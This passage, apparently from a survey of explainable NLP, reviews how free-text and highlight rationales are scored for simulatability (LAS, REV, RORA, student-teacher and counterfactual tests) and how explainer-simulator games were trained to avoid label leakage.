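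MT-RE, which generates its rationale without access to the predicted label, has the lowest LAS on both datasets. Its non-leaking rationales tended to mislead the simulator, as expected when nothing makes the rationale agree with the label. ST-RE's rationales, by contrast, mostly leaked on items where the output was already easy to guess from the input, so they could add little to the simulator's accuracy.

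The SNLI scores are less certain than the CommonsenseQA scores. Nearly all human rationales for SNLI leak, so half of their LAS comes from the roughly 3% of items whose rationales don't. The confidence intervals are also wide for the two designs that explain a given label, because few of their rationales are non-leaking.

Repeating the training with two other random seeds usually preserved the ranking of the designs, but some scores changed a lot. MT-RE scored −5.55 and −4.66 on SNLI in the repeats, and MT-RA ranged from −1.31 to 6.33 on CommonsenseQA. When the simulator was changed to RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model, the LAS of human rationales on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09 ± 2.69. The evidence that human rationales help a simulator is therefore solid for CommonsenseQA but weak for SNLI.

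### Does LAS agree with people?

Hase and colleagues checked their automatic simulator against human judgement in two ways. In the first, three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 items. Ideally, human experts would have replaced the model throughout, but covering less than 1% of the data took 1,800 responses. Each researcher saw any given item in only one form, either the input alone, the rationale alone or both together. The items came from both datasets and included human and ST-RA rationales. Human and automatic judgements of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in order and 0 no relationship. For the item-level LAS score, which is −1, 0 or +1, the correlation was 0.29.

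These figures support the leakage indicator more than the score built on it. But the researchers could still guess the label from 87 of the 214 rationales that the T5 simulator classed as non-leaking. Of the 159 items with an automatic score of +1, only 50 had a human score of +1, and most of the rest scored 0. The researchers could often predict the output from the input alone when T5 could not. People were also better at simulating people, and models at simulating models, by 12.83 percentage points on average.

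For the second check, crowd workers rated how well rationales supported their answers on a five-point scale. After removing unreliable workers, Hase and colleagues had 902 sets of ratings. The ratings did not correspond to LAS. On SNLI, for example, leaking rationales that corrected the simulator's guess averaged 3.18, and those that made no difference averaged 3.25.

Leakage was the best predictor of the ratings. In a regression on the simulator's three kinds of guess, rationales that gave away the label were rated 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 higher on SNLI. Favourable ratings are therefore poor evidence that a rationale does more than restate the label. This doesn't show that LAS is wrong, because the workers could see the answer and did not have to predict anything.

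### The label itself as a test case

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested simulatability measures from the opposite premise. They argue that a good measure of agreement should give its highest score to a "rationale" that consists only of the predicted label, because nothing agrees with the label more than the label itself.

Pretrained simulators did badly on this test. On e-SNLI, they gained only 9.10 points from being given the label, because they could already predict most outputs from the sentence pair. Randomly initialised simulators gained 54.77 points, and their gains differed by only 1.85 points between the task model's correct and incorrect predictions, compared with 32.97 points for the pretrained simulators. The same rationale can therefore score very differently depending on whether the simulator was pretrained.

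An untrained simulator is only a partial solution, since it may reason less like the task model or a human reader. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that using the label itself as the rationale maximises agreement but reveals very little about how the model reasons. They conclude that evaluation should move beyond agreement between rationale and label.

Poché and colleagues recommend a label-leakage baseline for a different purpose, which is to make sure that a ranking favours meaningful explanations. They also advise researchers to use several simulators, report results separately for each, and run enough seeds for stable estimates. The spread in the LAS results supports this advice.

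### Hiding the rationale at test time

Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by showing the simulator explanations while it is learning, but not when it is tested. They compare this to graduate admissions, where an applicant can learn to predict future decisions by studying past applications and their outcomes. Good explanations of the past decisions should improve those predictions, but an explanation such as "We received far too many applications" would not.

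In their test, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, which is the task model. One copy of the student trains on inputs and the teacher's outputs, and another also receives the teacher's explanations. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without any explanations. Write f_T for the teacher, f_S for the student trained without explanations and f_S,E for the student trained with them. The student's accuracy is the share of new inputs on which it matches the teacher:

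A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

The value of the explanations is how much training with them increases the student's agreement with the teacher, A(f_S,E, f_T) − A(f_S, f_T). An explanation that only encodes the label adds nothing, because the student already has the label during training.

Pruthi and colleagues tested the method on highlighted words rather than free text. The teacher classified film reviews, and each explanation marked 10% of a review's words. Trivial explanations marked the first 10% of the words for a positive label and the next 10% for a negative one, so they would reveal the label in any test that showed explanations to the simulator. With 1,000 training reviews, one student matched the teacher 91.5% of the time without explanations, 82.8% with the trivial ones and 93.9% with highlights taken from the teacher's attention weights.

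The protection was incomplete. When a small student with no pretraining learned to predict the highlights as a second task on 4,000 reviews, it improved from 71.1% to 77.4% with trivial highlights and to 75.8% with random ones. Some of the gain in this test can evidently come from the extra training task, so comparing with random explanations is as important as comparing with no explanations.

The test also gives one score to a whole set of explanations, so it cannot identify a bad one, and the result depends on how the student learns. In a version with 30 crowd workers, those who had studied random highlights correctly predicted the teacher's outputs 75% of the time, compared with 68% and 69% for two real explanation methods. The differences were not statistically significant.

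Zhao and Daumé (2025) adapted the test to free text in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*. Their student learns to write the teacher's answer and then the teacher's rationale, so at test time it can answer without a rationale. They used this method to compare rationales from before and after training that aimed to make them more consistent with the prediction, and found improvements of 1.5% to 9.7%.

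*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared a student test with one in which a language model reads the explanation while predicting. The two tests agreed best for chain-of-thought reasoning, but their agreement was weak or negative for sentences that list the most influential parts of the input. An explanation that helps a reader immediately therefore does not always help a student learn.

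### REV: measuring new information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, instead measure how much a rationale adds to a "vacuous rationale", a sentence that merely combines the input and the label. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

Their measure uses two evaluator models. One predicts the label y from the vacuous rationale b, and the other predicts it from b together with the real rationale r. The score is the difference between their log-probabilities for the label:

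REV(x, y, r) = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

If the rationale raises the probability of the label from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If it lowers the probability to 0.3, the score is about −0.69. A score near zero means the rationale adds almost nothing beyond the vacuous sentence. Because the score uses probabilities, it can register changes too small to alter the simulator's guess.

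On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with explanations, vacuous rationales scored high on LAS but low on REV. Chen and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate how much information rationales added for 230 questions. REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as the workers did, but LAS did not. A model that wrote the rationale before the label scored higher on LAS than one that wrote it afterwards, whereas the workers rated the second model higher.

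Human rationales scored 0.79 on ECQA but only 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to e-SNLI's formulaic explanations. Jiang and colleagues point out that a vacuous rationale can itself reveal the label, leaving nothing for the real rationale to add, which could also contribute to the low score. For the stick pair, the vacuous rationale would be that holding a stick contradicts walking away empty-handed. An evaluator can read the label from that, so even a good explanation about hands would score close to zero.

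REV also doesn't measure whether a rationale is true, and it depends on the quality of the human rationales used to train the evaluators. It can give a high score to a rationale for a wrong label. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it is a strength for simulatability, because a rationale should reveal the model's output even when the model is wrong.

### RORA: training an evaluator to ignore leaks

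Jiang and colleagues designed RORA to ignore the leaking parts of a rationale and score the rest. It has three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. The words that most influence its predictions across the dataset are treated as leaks, on the assumption that such a model can learn shortcuts but not reasoning.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, leaving most of the rationale unchanged. A rationale that ends "The answer is True" would also appear in a version that ends "The answer is False".
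3. An evaluator learns to predict the correct label from the input and all versions of the rationale. A penalty pushes it towards a rule that works equally well on every version, so it cannot rely on the words that change.

Deleting the leaking words would not work as well, because the gaps can reveal what was removed. For instance, a gap before a verb often means the missing word was "not".

The final score compares this evaluator, Φ, with a baseline, Θ, that sees only the input, averaged over the test items:

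RORA = E[log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)]

Jiang and colleagues compared measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They scored the human rationales, the same rationales with the answer added, vacuous rationales and bare statements of the answer. The measures use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Measure | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Vacuous rationale | Answer only |
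|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Gain in predicting the correct label | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The last row shows the variant of simulatability gain that Wiegreffe and colleagues used. Only RORA both scores the human rationales above the empty ones and barely changes when the answer is added. Without the three protective steps, the same evaluator scored the bare answer at 0.673 and the human rationale at 0.121. RORA also correlated better with people's ratings of individual rationales, at 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV.

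These results make RORA the best of the four at resisting leakage, but the tests covered only question answering. In e-SNLI, the words that reveal the label are often part of the reason, as with "not empty-handed", so removing their influence could also remove some of the explanation. RORA also depends on its settings, because a very strong penalty pushes every score towards zero. Like REV, it does not measure whether a rationale is factually correct. In these tests it measured support for the dataset's answer, so it would need the task model's outputs as labels to measure simulatability.

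### Information about the task or about the model

A rationale can avoid leakage and still contain little information about the particular model that wrote it. It may only help the simulator solve the task, which also helps the simulator predict any model that usually answers correctly.

Hong and Roth swapped rationales between models to test how much a rationale reveals about the model that wrote it. A language model predicted how three other models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages, after reading reasoning on a different question about the same passage. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 percentage points, and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the task, and the difference of about six points is a better estimate of what the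 reasoning reveals about Llama itself.

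## How does the cooperative game between explainer and simulator work, and did it improve rationales?

A score for rationales can also be used to train an explainer to produce whatever helps a simulator guess the task model's output, rather than to copy human explanations. Researchers treat this as a cooperative game because the explainer and the simulator succeed or fail together. The game has worked well when the explainer sent highlighted words or short factual claims, although people did not always benefit as much as model simulators. For free-text rationales, the gains in the original 2020 experiment were smaller than the differences between repeated training runs.

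### A signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a philosophy paper that builds on Lewis's work, notes that both players want the action to fit the state. In Lewis's best-known example, the sexton of a Boston church hangs up one lantern if British troops are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Paul Revere gives the matching warning.

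Treviso and Martins based their explanation game on Lewis's. The parts correspond as follows, with the stick pair as the example:

| Signalling game | Explanation game | Stick example |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | The task model's output | "contradiction" |
| Sender | Explainer | Sees the two sentences and usually the output |
| Signal | Rationale | A sentence about sticks and hands |
| Receiver | Simulator | Sees the rationale and, in some versions, the two sentences |
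| Action | The simulator's guess | "contradiction" |
| Shared payoff | Both succeed if the guess matches the output | Both succeed |

The explainer and simulator can easily win the game if the explainer just states the label. With three labels, three different messages are enough, and they don't have to make sense. An explainer could send a comma for entailment, a full stop for neutral and a dash for contradiction. A simulator trained alongside it would learn which label each mark stood for, but the marks wouldn't explain why the classifier chose that label.

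The game also has stable outcomes in which the players fail to communicate. If the sender always sends the same signal, the receiver gains nothing by paying attention to it, and if the receiver ignores the signal, the sender gains nothing by varying it.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, report that explainers trained directly for simulatability sometimes learned a code that leaked the label, selecting only punctuation marks or stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Every version of the game therefore needs a rule that prevents the explainer from leaking the label or removes the reward for doing so.

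### An early version with birds

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to explain why a photograph shows a particular species of bird. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species, with five human-written sentences for each photograph. The sentences describe the birds but do not explain the species labels. For example, a sentence about a large, white-necked bird with a black back fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross. An explanation should mention a feature that distinguishes them, such as the grebe's red eye.

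The network received the photograph and a predicted species and wrote a sentence. Training minimised this quantity:

L_R − λ·E[R_D]

The relevance loss, L_R, is small when the network gives a high probability to the words of a human sentence. R_D is a reward for being distinctive, E is its average over the sentences the network might write, and λ is the reward's weight. To calculate the reward, a second network, which stayed fixed during training, read only the generated sentence and estimated the probability of the correct species. This network identified the correct species for 22% of the human sentences it had not seen before, which was enough to guide the training even though many of the sentences fit several birds.

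Hendricks and colleagues found that the resulting sentences were more distinctive than ordinary captions. They measured this by comparing the generated sentences with human sentences about the same species. They avoided using the second network as the measure because some of their models had been trained to score well on it. Any explanation game needs the same precaution, since an explainer can learn the quirks of the simulator it trained with.

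The reward depended on the correct species, not on the classifier's output, so it measured how well a sentence identified the bird. Hendricks and colleagues explicitly aimed for what they call justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits an output, rather than introspection, which explains how the model reached that output.

A system could also still use a form of the trivial strategy. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Grounding Visual Explanations* that a system can learn to mention a feature that is common in a species without looking at the photograph. If it says "red beak" for every cardinal, the phrase conveys little more than the label. Their method therefore adds a critic that extracts each descriptive phrase, looks for a matching region of the image, and checks whether the phrase fits what is there.

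### Messages made of words from the text

Treviso and Martins rewarded the explainer for revealing the classifier's own output. Each message was an unordered set of up to five words from a film review or four from an SNLI premise. The simulator, which they call the layperson, saw only these words and, for SNLI, the full hypothesis. They kept the layperson simple because a more powerful model might succeed even with bad explanations. The communication success rate is the share of texts on which the layperson's guess matches the classifier's output.

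The researchers first measured this success rate for existing explanation methods. Longer messages raised it up to a point, then lowered it. A message that contains the whole text doesn't show what mattered to the classifier, so the layperson has to classify the text without that information.

They then trained an explainer and a layperson together. Write m for the message, h for the classifier's internal representation of the text, and h̃ for the explainer's attempt to predict that representation. The joint loss is:

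L = −log p(ŷ | m) + λ·‖h̃ − h‖²

The first part is small when the message lets the layperson guess the classifier's output. Treviso and Martins call the second part a faithfulness term, because it pushes the explainer to follow the classifier's internal state. They gave the two parts equal weight. The faithfulness term constrains the explainer fairly loosely, since an explainer could predict the internal state accurately and still select words that had little influence on the label.

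Two further rules were meant to prevent the explainer and simulator from communicating in code. The explainer could not select any of 127 stopwords, and it usually didn't receive the classifier's output during training. By the end of training, it received the output 20% of the time.

For the final test, two people read the messages for 200 film reviews and two others read those for 200 SNLI pairs. The table shows how often model and human laypeople guessed the classifier's output, in per cent:

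| How the words were chosen | Reviews: model | Reviews: people | SNLI: model | SNLI: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer trained in the game | 98.50 | 96.75 | 93.50 | 58.00 |
| Words with the most attention | 93.00 | 89.25 | 76.50 | 72.00 |
| Repeatedly removing the most attended word | 94.00 | 89.25 | 73.50 | 72.50 |
| Words with the largest gradients | 84.50 | 73.50 | 72.50 | 65.75 |

On film reviews, the game helped both models and people predict the classifier's decisions. One review called an old detective series bland and badly cast but praised its "excellent" theme song. The attention method selected the words "wished excellent remembered miscast figuring", and the model layperson wrongly guessed that the classifier had called the review positive. The trained explainer selected "bland badly something", and the layperson correctly guessed negative.

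On SNLI, the game made the explanations much better for the model and worse for people. The human readers were unsure of their answer for 65% of the trained explainer's messages, compared with 25% for the attention method. The likely reason is that no word in a premise means "contradiction" by itself, whereas a word such as "bland" suggests a negative review to anyone. The explainer can still use certain words to signal contradiction if the simulator learns the association, but a person who wasn't part of the training can't decode them.

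Treviso and Martins looked for codes by measuring the variety of the selected words with Shannon entropy, which is low when an explainer keeps reusing the same few words. The check worked on film reviews. When the explainer could always see the output, the success rate rose to 99.92%, but entropy fell to 3.72, from 6.16 when the output was always hidden. On SNLI, however, showing the output 20% of the time raised the success rate from 80.74% to 93.44% without changing the entropy. Varied vocabulary therefore does not guarantee that people will understand the messages.

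### The free-text game

Hase and colleagues applied the cooperative game to rationales in ordinary sentences. One player was a task model with either the MT-RE or the MT-RA design. In MT-RA, the explainer also sees the predicted label. The other player was a simulator, trained alongside the task model to predict its output.

Free text needs a different safeguard, because a ban on certain words would be easy to get around. The researchers instead made the explainer pay for leakage. For an input x, a rationale e and an output ŷ, the reward is:

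r = α·p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α)·p(ŷ | e)

The first term is the probability the simulator assigns to the right output given the input and the rationale. The second is the probability it assigns to that output given the rationale alone. The weight α, which is separate from the α in L_MT, balances helping the simulator against avoiding leakage.

Suppose the task model outputs "contradiction" for the stick pair and α is 0.5. With the rationale "The answer is contradiction", the simulator might assign that label a probability of 0.99 with the input and 0.98 without it, giving a reward of 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.005. With the rationale "A person who holds a stick has something in their hand", the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.45, giving a reward of 0.5 × 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. The informative rationale's reward is 45 times as large, even though the simulator's probability with the input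 is slightly lower.

The task model's full loss has three parts:

L = λ₁·L_task + λ₂·L_LM + λ₃·L_exp

As before, L_task rewards correct labels and L_LM rewards imitation of human rationales. The new term, L_exp, is low when the rationales help the simulator predict the task model's labels without leaking them. L_exp acts only on the rationales because, if it also acted on the predictions, the task model could become perfectly simulatable by giving every input the same label. The labels and rationales share one network, so training on L_exp could affect accuracy indirectly. The largest change in accuracy was a drop of 3.37 percentage points on CommonsenseQA, which was not statistically significant.

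### Training through a choice of words

A neural network normally learns by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how a tiny change would affect the loss, then adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers it. This calculation doesn't work when the explainer has to choose words.

If the explainer gives "not" a probability of 0.51 as the next word and "still" a probability of 0.49, it chooses "not", and the simulator reads that word. A tiny change to a weight might turn the probabilities into 0.511 and 0.489, but the simulator would read the same word and make the same guess. The calculated effect of the change is zero, so the explainer learns nothing. A change large enough to make "still" more probable would make the simulator's input jump from one word to another, and there is no gradient at a jump.

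Hase and colleagues tried two ways round this obstacle. The first is an argmax relaxation, where "argmax" means picking the most probable word. The simulator receives the chosen word, but when the program calculates gradients, it treats the input as a blend of words in proportion to their probabilities, here 51% "not" and 49% "still". The simulator's guess changes smoothly with the blend, so the program can work out which words the explainer should make more probable. The gradients are only approximate, because the simulator never received a blend. With this method, L_exp uses the logarithms of the two probabilities in the reward.

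The second method is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Hendricks and colleagues had also used. It treats the simulator as a black box that returns a score. The explainer writes a rationale and receives its reward, and training then makes that rationale more probable in proportion to the reward. The method relies on this identity:

∇E[r] = E[r·∇log p(e)]

The left side is the gradient of the average reward, which is hard to calculate directly. The right side needs only the reward of each rationale and the gradient of its log-probability, which are both available. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because each rationale receives a single reward for all its words. If that reward is 0.225, every word in the rationale becomes more probable, including words that made no difference.

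### Results of the free-text game

The table gives leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The "no game" column repeats the scores of the same designs trained only on labels and human rationales.

| Dataset and design | No game | Game, argmax relaxation | Game, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −10.08 ± 1.72 | −10.80 ± 1.51 |
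| SNLI, MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 3.03 ± 4.72 | −0.61 ± 0.45 |
| CommonsenseQA, MT-RE | −7.07 ± 3.59 | −6.32 ± 3.27 | −5.04 ± 3.55 |
| CommonsenseQA, MT-RA | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 3.08 ± 3.79 | −9.15 ± 2.95 |

With the argmax relaxation, three of the four scores rose, but only the change for MT-RE on SNLI was statistically significant. Even that score stayed well below zero, so on this measure the rationales still did more harm than good.

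The penalty reduced leakage. For MT-RA on CommonsenseQA, the share of rationales that revealed the label fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. The simulator's accuracy when given both the input and the rationale also fell, from 92.31% to 87.68%, as expected if some of the earlier accuracy came from leaks.

REINFORCE was less reliable. Its training was unstable, so Hase and colleagues advise caution with its results. It improved MT-RE on SNLI by about as much as the relaxation did, but MT-RA on CommonsenseQA became much worse, and the simulator's accuracy there dropped to 77.47%. For MT-RA on SNLI, accuracy fell from 99.97% to 93.05% and LAS ended close to zero. This resembles a failed signalling game, in which the messages no longer give the receiver much information.

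BLEU, which measures similarity to human rationales, fell in all eight cases. The largest drop was from 19.41 to 9.83, for MT-RA on SNLI with REINFORCE. The rationales moved away from human wording, but this doesn't show that they became worse, because BLEU is a poor guide to simulatability.

Hase and colleagues also scored the models on a second portion of each dataset, where the argmax relaxation raised all four scores by 2.3 to 4.5 points. This makes it more likely that these particular trained models really improved slightly on their counterparts.

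Whether the game caused the improvement is much less clear. Trained without the game on two other random seeds, MT-RE scored −5.55 and −4.66 on SNLI, both better than the −10.08 it reached with the game. The significance test accounts for the choice of test items but not for random variation in training, and the researchers trained each version of the game only once. A change of seed alone could therefore have produced the single significant gain.

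### Why were the gains so small?

One likely reason is that the leakage penalty carried little weight. Hase and colleagues chose α by trying different values and keeping the one with the best LAS, which turned out to be 0.8 or 0.9. The earlier example gives very different rewards at those values:

| Rationale | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is contradiction" | 0.005 | 0.596 | 0.793 |
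| "A person who holds a stick has something in their hand" | 0.225 | 0.630 | 0.765 |

At α = 0.8 the informative rationale scores only slightly higher than stating the label, and at 0.9 stating the label scores higher. The SNLI runs with the argmax relaxation used 0.9, with logarithms of the probabilities, which give the same order in this example. The probabilities here are invented, so they only illustrate how easily a high α can make the score favour leakage again.

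The simulator may also have been bad at detecting leaks. Hase and colleagues found that nearly all the probabilities their T5 simulator assigned from rationales alone were just above one third, the level of a random guess among three labels. They avoided this problem in scoring by checking only whether the simulator's guess was right, but the training reward used the probabilities themselves. If the simulator in the game behaved the same way, a blatant leak and a subtle rationale would have received almost the same penalty. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator also wasn't trained to guess from the rationale alone, even though the penalty depends on that guess.

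Two terms of the loss also conflicted. L_LM trains the explainer to imitate human rationales, nearly all of which leak on SNLI, while L_exp penalises leakage. With the argmax relaxation, L_LM had a weight of 0.15 and L_exp a weight of 0.5. With REINFORCE, the weights were 0.025 and 0.95. This left little to keep the sentences close to normal language and may have contributed to the instability.

MT-RE had a further disadvantage because its explainer doesn't see the predicted label. A reward can train the explainer to write rationales that fit the likely label, but not to report a label it isn't given.

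Computing time also limited the experiment. The argmax relaxation took five days on one graphics processor for SNLI, even with 10% of the training data. To save time, the researchers used a simulator with 60 million parameters during training, then measured LAS with a new one of 220 million. Switching simulators is good practice, for the reason Hendricks and colleagues gave, but it also meant that the explainer had been trained to help a weaker simulator than the one used to measure LAS. Hase and colleagues add that joint training may widen the gap between explanations that help a model and those that help a person.

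The design affected LAS more than the game did. ST-RA, which generates a rationale for every possible label, had a higher LAS on both datasets than any version of the game, despite being trained without a simulator's reward. Hase and colleagues did not try the game with that design.

### Explanations that help a student learn

Fernandes and colleagues changed the game so that stating the label in an explanation would not help the simulator. They built on the test by Pruthi and colleagues, in which a student model sees explanations only during training, when it already has the task model's labels.

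Their method, Scaffold-Maximizing Training or SMaT, has two nested steps:

1. The student learns from explained examples. Its loss is L_sim + β·L_expl, where L_sim is low when it matches the task model's output and L_expl is low when its own explanation matches the explainer's.
2. The explainer then changes so that the updated student has a lower L_sim on other examples, for which it receives no explanations.

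The second step has to work out how changing the explanations would have changed what the student learned, and therefore its later guesses. Doing this for a full training run would take far too much computation, so SMaT looks only one small learning step ahead and repeats the process many times.

The explanations were weights on the words of a text rather than sentences. Fernandes and colleagues used transformers, networks with many attention heads that each weight the words differently. The explainer learned to combine the heads into a single weighting. For the film review classifier, it had only 48 numbers to adjust, one for each head, which left little room for a private code between explainer and simulator.

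The table shows the percentage of cases in which students matched the film review classifier after learning from different numbers of reviews. Each figure is the median for five students.

| Explanations during learning | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.72 | 83.44 | 84.84 |
| Best of five existing methods | 84.83 | 85.72 | 91.47 |
| SMaT | 91.48 | 92.56 | 92.84 |

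With SMaT, students learned as much from 500 reviews as they did from 2,000 with the best existing method. The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On an image classification task with 9,000 examples, students matched the classifier 85.96% of the time with SMaT, 85.92% with an ordinary average of the attention heads, and 85.20% with no explanations.

The film review results are much stronger than those of the free-text game, but the main comparison did not include random explanations, which had also helped one of the students in the test by Pruthi and colleagues. The method was also sensitive to how it combined the heads. In translation rating, the students' ratings correlated at 0.863 with the task model's when SMaT set most heads to exactly zero. When it used a standard formula that keeps every head, the correlation was 0.744, lower than the 0.772 that students reached without explanations.

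Fernandes and colleagues also compared the explanations with human judgement. On film reviews, SMaT's weights matched the words people had marked as important better than those of any of the five existing methods. For images, three volunteers ranked SMaT's explanations as closest to how they would explain the decision themselves. These tests measured plausibility and didn't ask people to predict the model's output. SMaT needs explanations that can change smoothly, so applying it to sentences would bring back the problem of choosing words.

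### A speaker and a listener

*Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) again uses bird photographs, in a game that keeps the original signalling structure. A speaker receives an image classifier's internal representation of a photograph and selects a few claims from a fixed list, such as "black wing: yes". A listener reads the claims without seeing the photograph and guesses which species the classifier predicted. The list for birds contains 312 claims about appearance and no species names, so the speaker can't state the label.

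The speaker learns from comparisons between messages. Each round of training has these steps:

1. The speaker produces four candidate messages for a photograph.
2. The program ranks them by how many of their claims are true, plus 0.2 times the probability that the listener gives to the classifier's prediction.
3. The ranking yields six pairs of a better and a worse message. Direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models, makes the better message in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.
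4. The listener trains on messages from the updated speaker.

Comparisons avoid the gradient problem because training requires only a judgement of which message is better. People could in principle supply these preferences, but a model listener did so in these experiments. The ranking also depends on whether the claims are true, which discourages arbitrary codes.

The table shows how often the listener guessed the classifier's prediction. The "literal" speaker was trained only to make true claims, while the "pragmatic" speaker was also trained to help the listener.

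| Images | Possible labels | Claims per message | Literal speaker | Pragmatic speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13.49% | 52.76% |
| Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | 300 | 12 | 33.72% | 67.10% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 84.62% | 98.72% |

These gains are far larger than those in the free-text game, but this task is also easier to improve on because the listener has only the message, not the photograph. In the free-text game, the simulator could often predict the output from the input alone.

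Some of the gain may also come from a milder form of code. Teneggi and colleagues found that the pragmatic speaker tended to make similar claims about every bird with the same label, and they suggest it may succeed by settling on a constant explanation for each label. On chest X-rays, its claims were also less accurate than the literal speaker's. Even true claims may not describe what the classifier relied on, because the speaker can choose any claim that helps. The researchers suggest that future versions could credit only features with a statistically significant effect on the prediction.

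They also tested the messages on 40 people, who had to identify one of five species from the claims alone. The pragmatic speaker improved overall accuracy, and a version restricted to colours, patterns and the head did better still. The model listener identified the American goldfinch every time from the pragmatic speaker's messages, but people did so only 52% of the time, because claims such as "yellow belly" also fit the Wilson's warbler, another yellow bird in the test. The restricted speaker mentioned the goldfinch's black wings and forehead, and people's accuracy rose to 79%. But the restriction also ruled out claims about the bill, which had apparently helped people identify the warbler, and their accuracy on that species was 36%, compared with 60% for the unrestricted speaker. The researchers had picked species that the model listeners identified well, so the study does not show how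 people would do on harder birds.

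## Can a rationale be tested on inputs it was not written for?

Pruthi and colleagues dealt with label leakage by hiding the explanations at test time. Another solution is to leave the rationale visible and change what the simulator predicts. The simulator reads the rationale for an input x, then predicts the task model's output on a related input x′. Researchers call x′ a counterfactual input and this version of the measure counterfactual simulatability.

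### Why naming the label no longer wins

If x is the stick pair, we can make x′ by keeping the premise, in which an adult dressed in black holds a stick, and changing the hypothesis to "An adult is holding something". The rationale "The answer is contradiction" revealed the output on x, but it doesn't help the simulator predict the model's output on x′. The human rationale, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", is more useful because it suggests that the model treats a stick as something in the hand, so the simulator should predict entailment.

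The test can also expose a rationale that is plausible but unfaithful. A classifier might ignore the premise and output "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "empty-handed". If we changed the premise to "An adult dressed in black has nothing in either hand" and kept the original hypothesis, a simulator that relied on the rationale about sticks and hands would no longer predict a contradiction, but the classifier would still output one.

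A simulator can still score well by repeating the original answer. If the classifier keeps its label on 80 of 100 edited pairs, a simulator that always predicts "no change" is right 80% of the time, and a rationale that only names the label is enough for it to do this. Researchers can remove the reward for such rationales by showing the simulator the original answer both with and without the rationale. They can also choose inputs on which the output often changes. The simulator might still solve x′ by itself, so the comparison without a rationale matters here too. Hase and Potts use this kind of test as a training reward, and they warn the simulator in its instructions that the model is not perfectly accurate.

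### Generality and precision

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind REV, introduced two measures of counterfactual simulatability for free text in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* In one example, they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible, but it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, and GPT-4 answered no to that question.

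Precision is the share of related inputs on which the simulator's inference matches the model's output. Write C* for the set of related inputs about which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) for the answer the simulator infers, and ŷ(x′) for the model's actual output:

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = ŷ(x′)], summed over the inputs in C*

An explanation could score well on precision by applying only to near copies of the original question. Generality therefore measures how varied the inputs in C* are. With α as a measure of similarity between two inputs, it is:

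generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs in C*

One choice for α divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words across both, leaving out very common words. "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of their six different words ("hard", "find" and "Casablanca"). Their similarity is 0.5, so an explanation that covered only these two questions would have a generality of 0.5.

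People disagree about what an explanation implies, so Chen and colleagues told their annotators to keep a new question only if the original question, answer and explanation together entailed an answer to it. Annotators could use common sense only to fill in what the explanation left out. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails a yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" does not entail an answer to that question, so the annotators would exclude the question.

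The experiment tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with each model explaining either before or after answering. One task was StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions that Jiang and colleagues later used to test RORA. The other was to pick which of two replies people preferred. Language models wrote ten related questions per explanation for StrategyQA and six for the preference task. The simulators were people on StrategyQA and GPT-4 on the preference task.

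Precision ranged from 77% to 84% on StrategyQA and from 85% to 93% on the preference task. Explaining before answering gave no clear advantage. When the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation.

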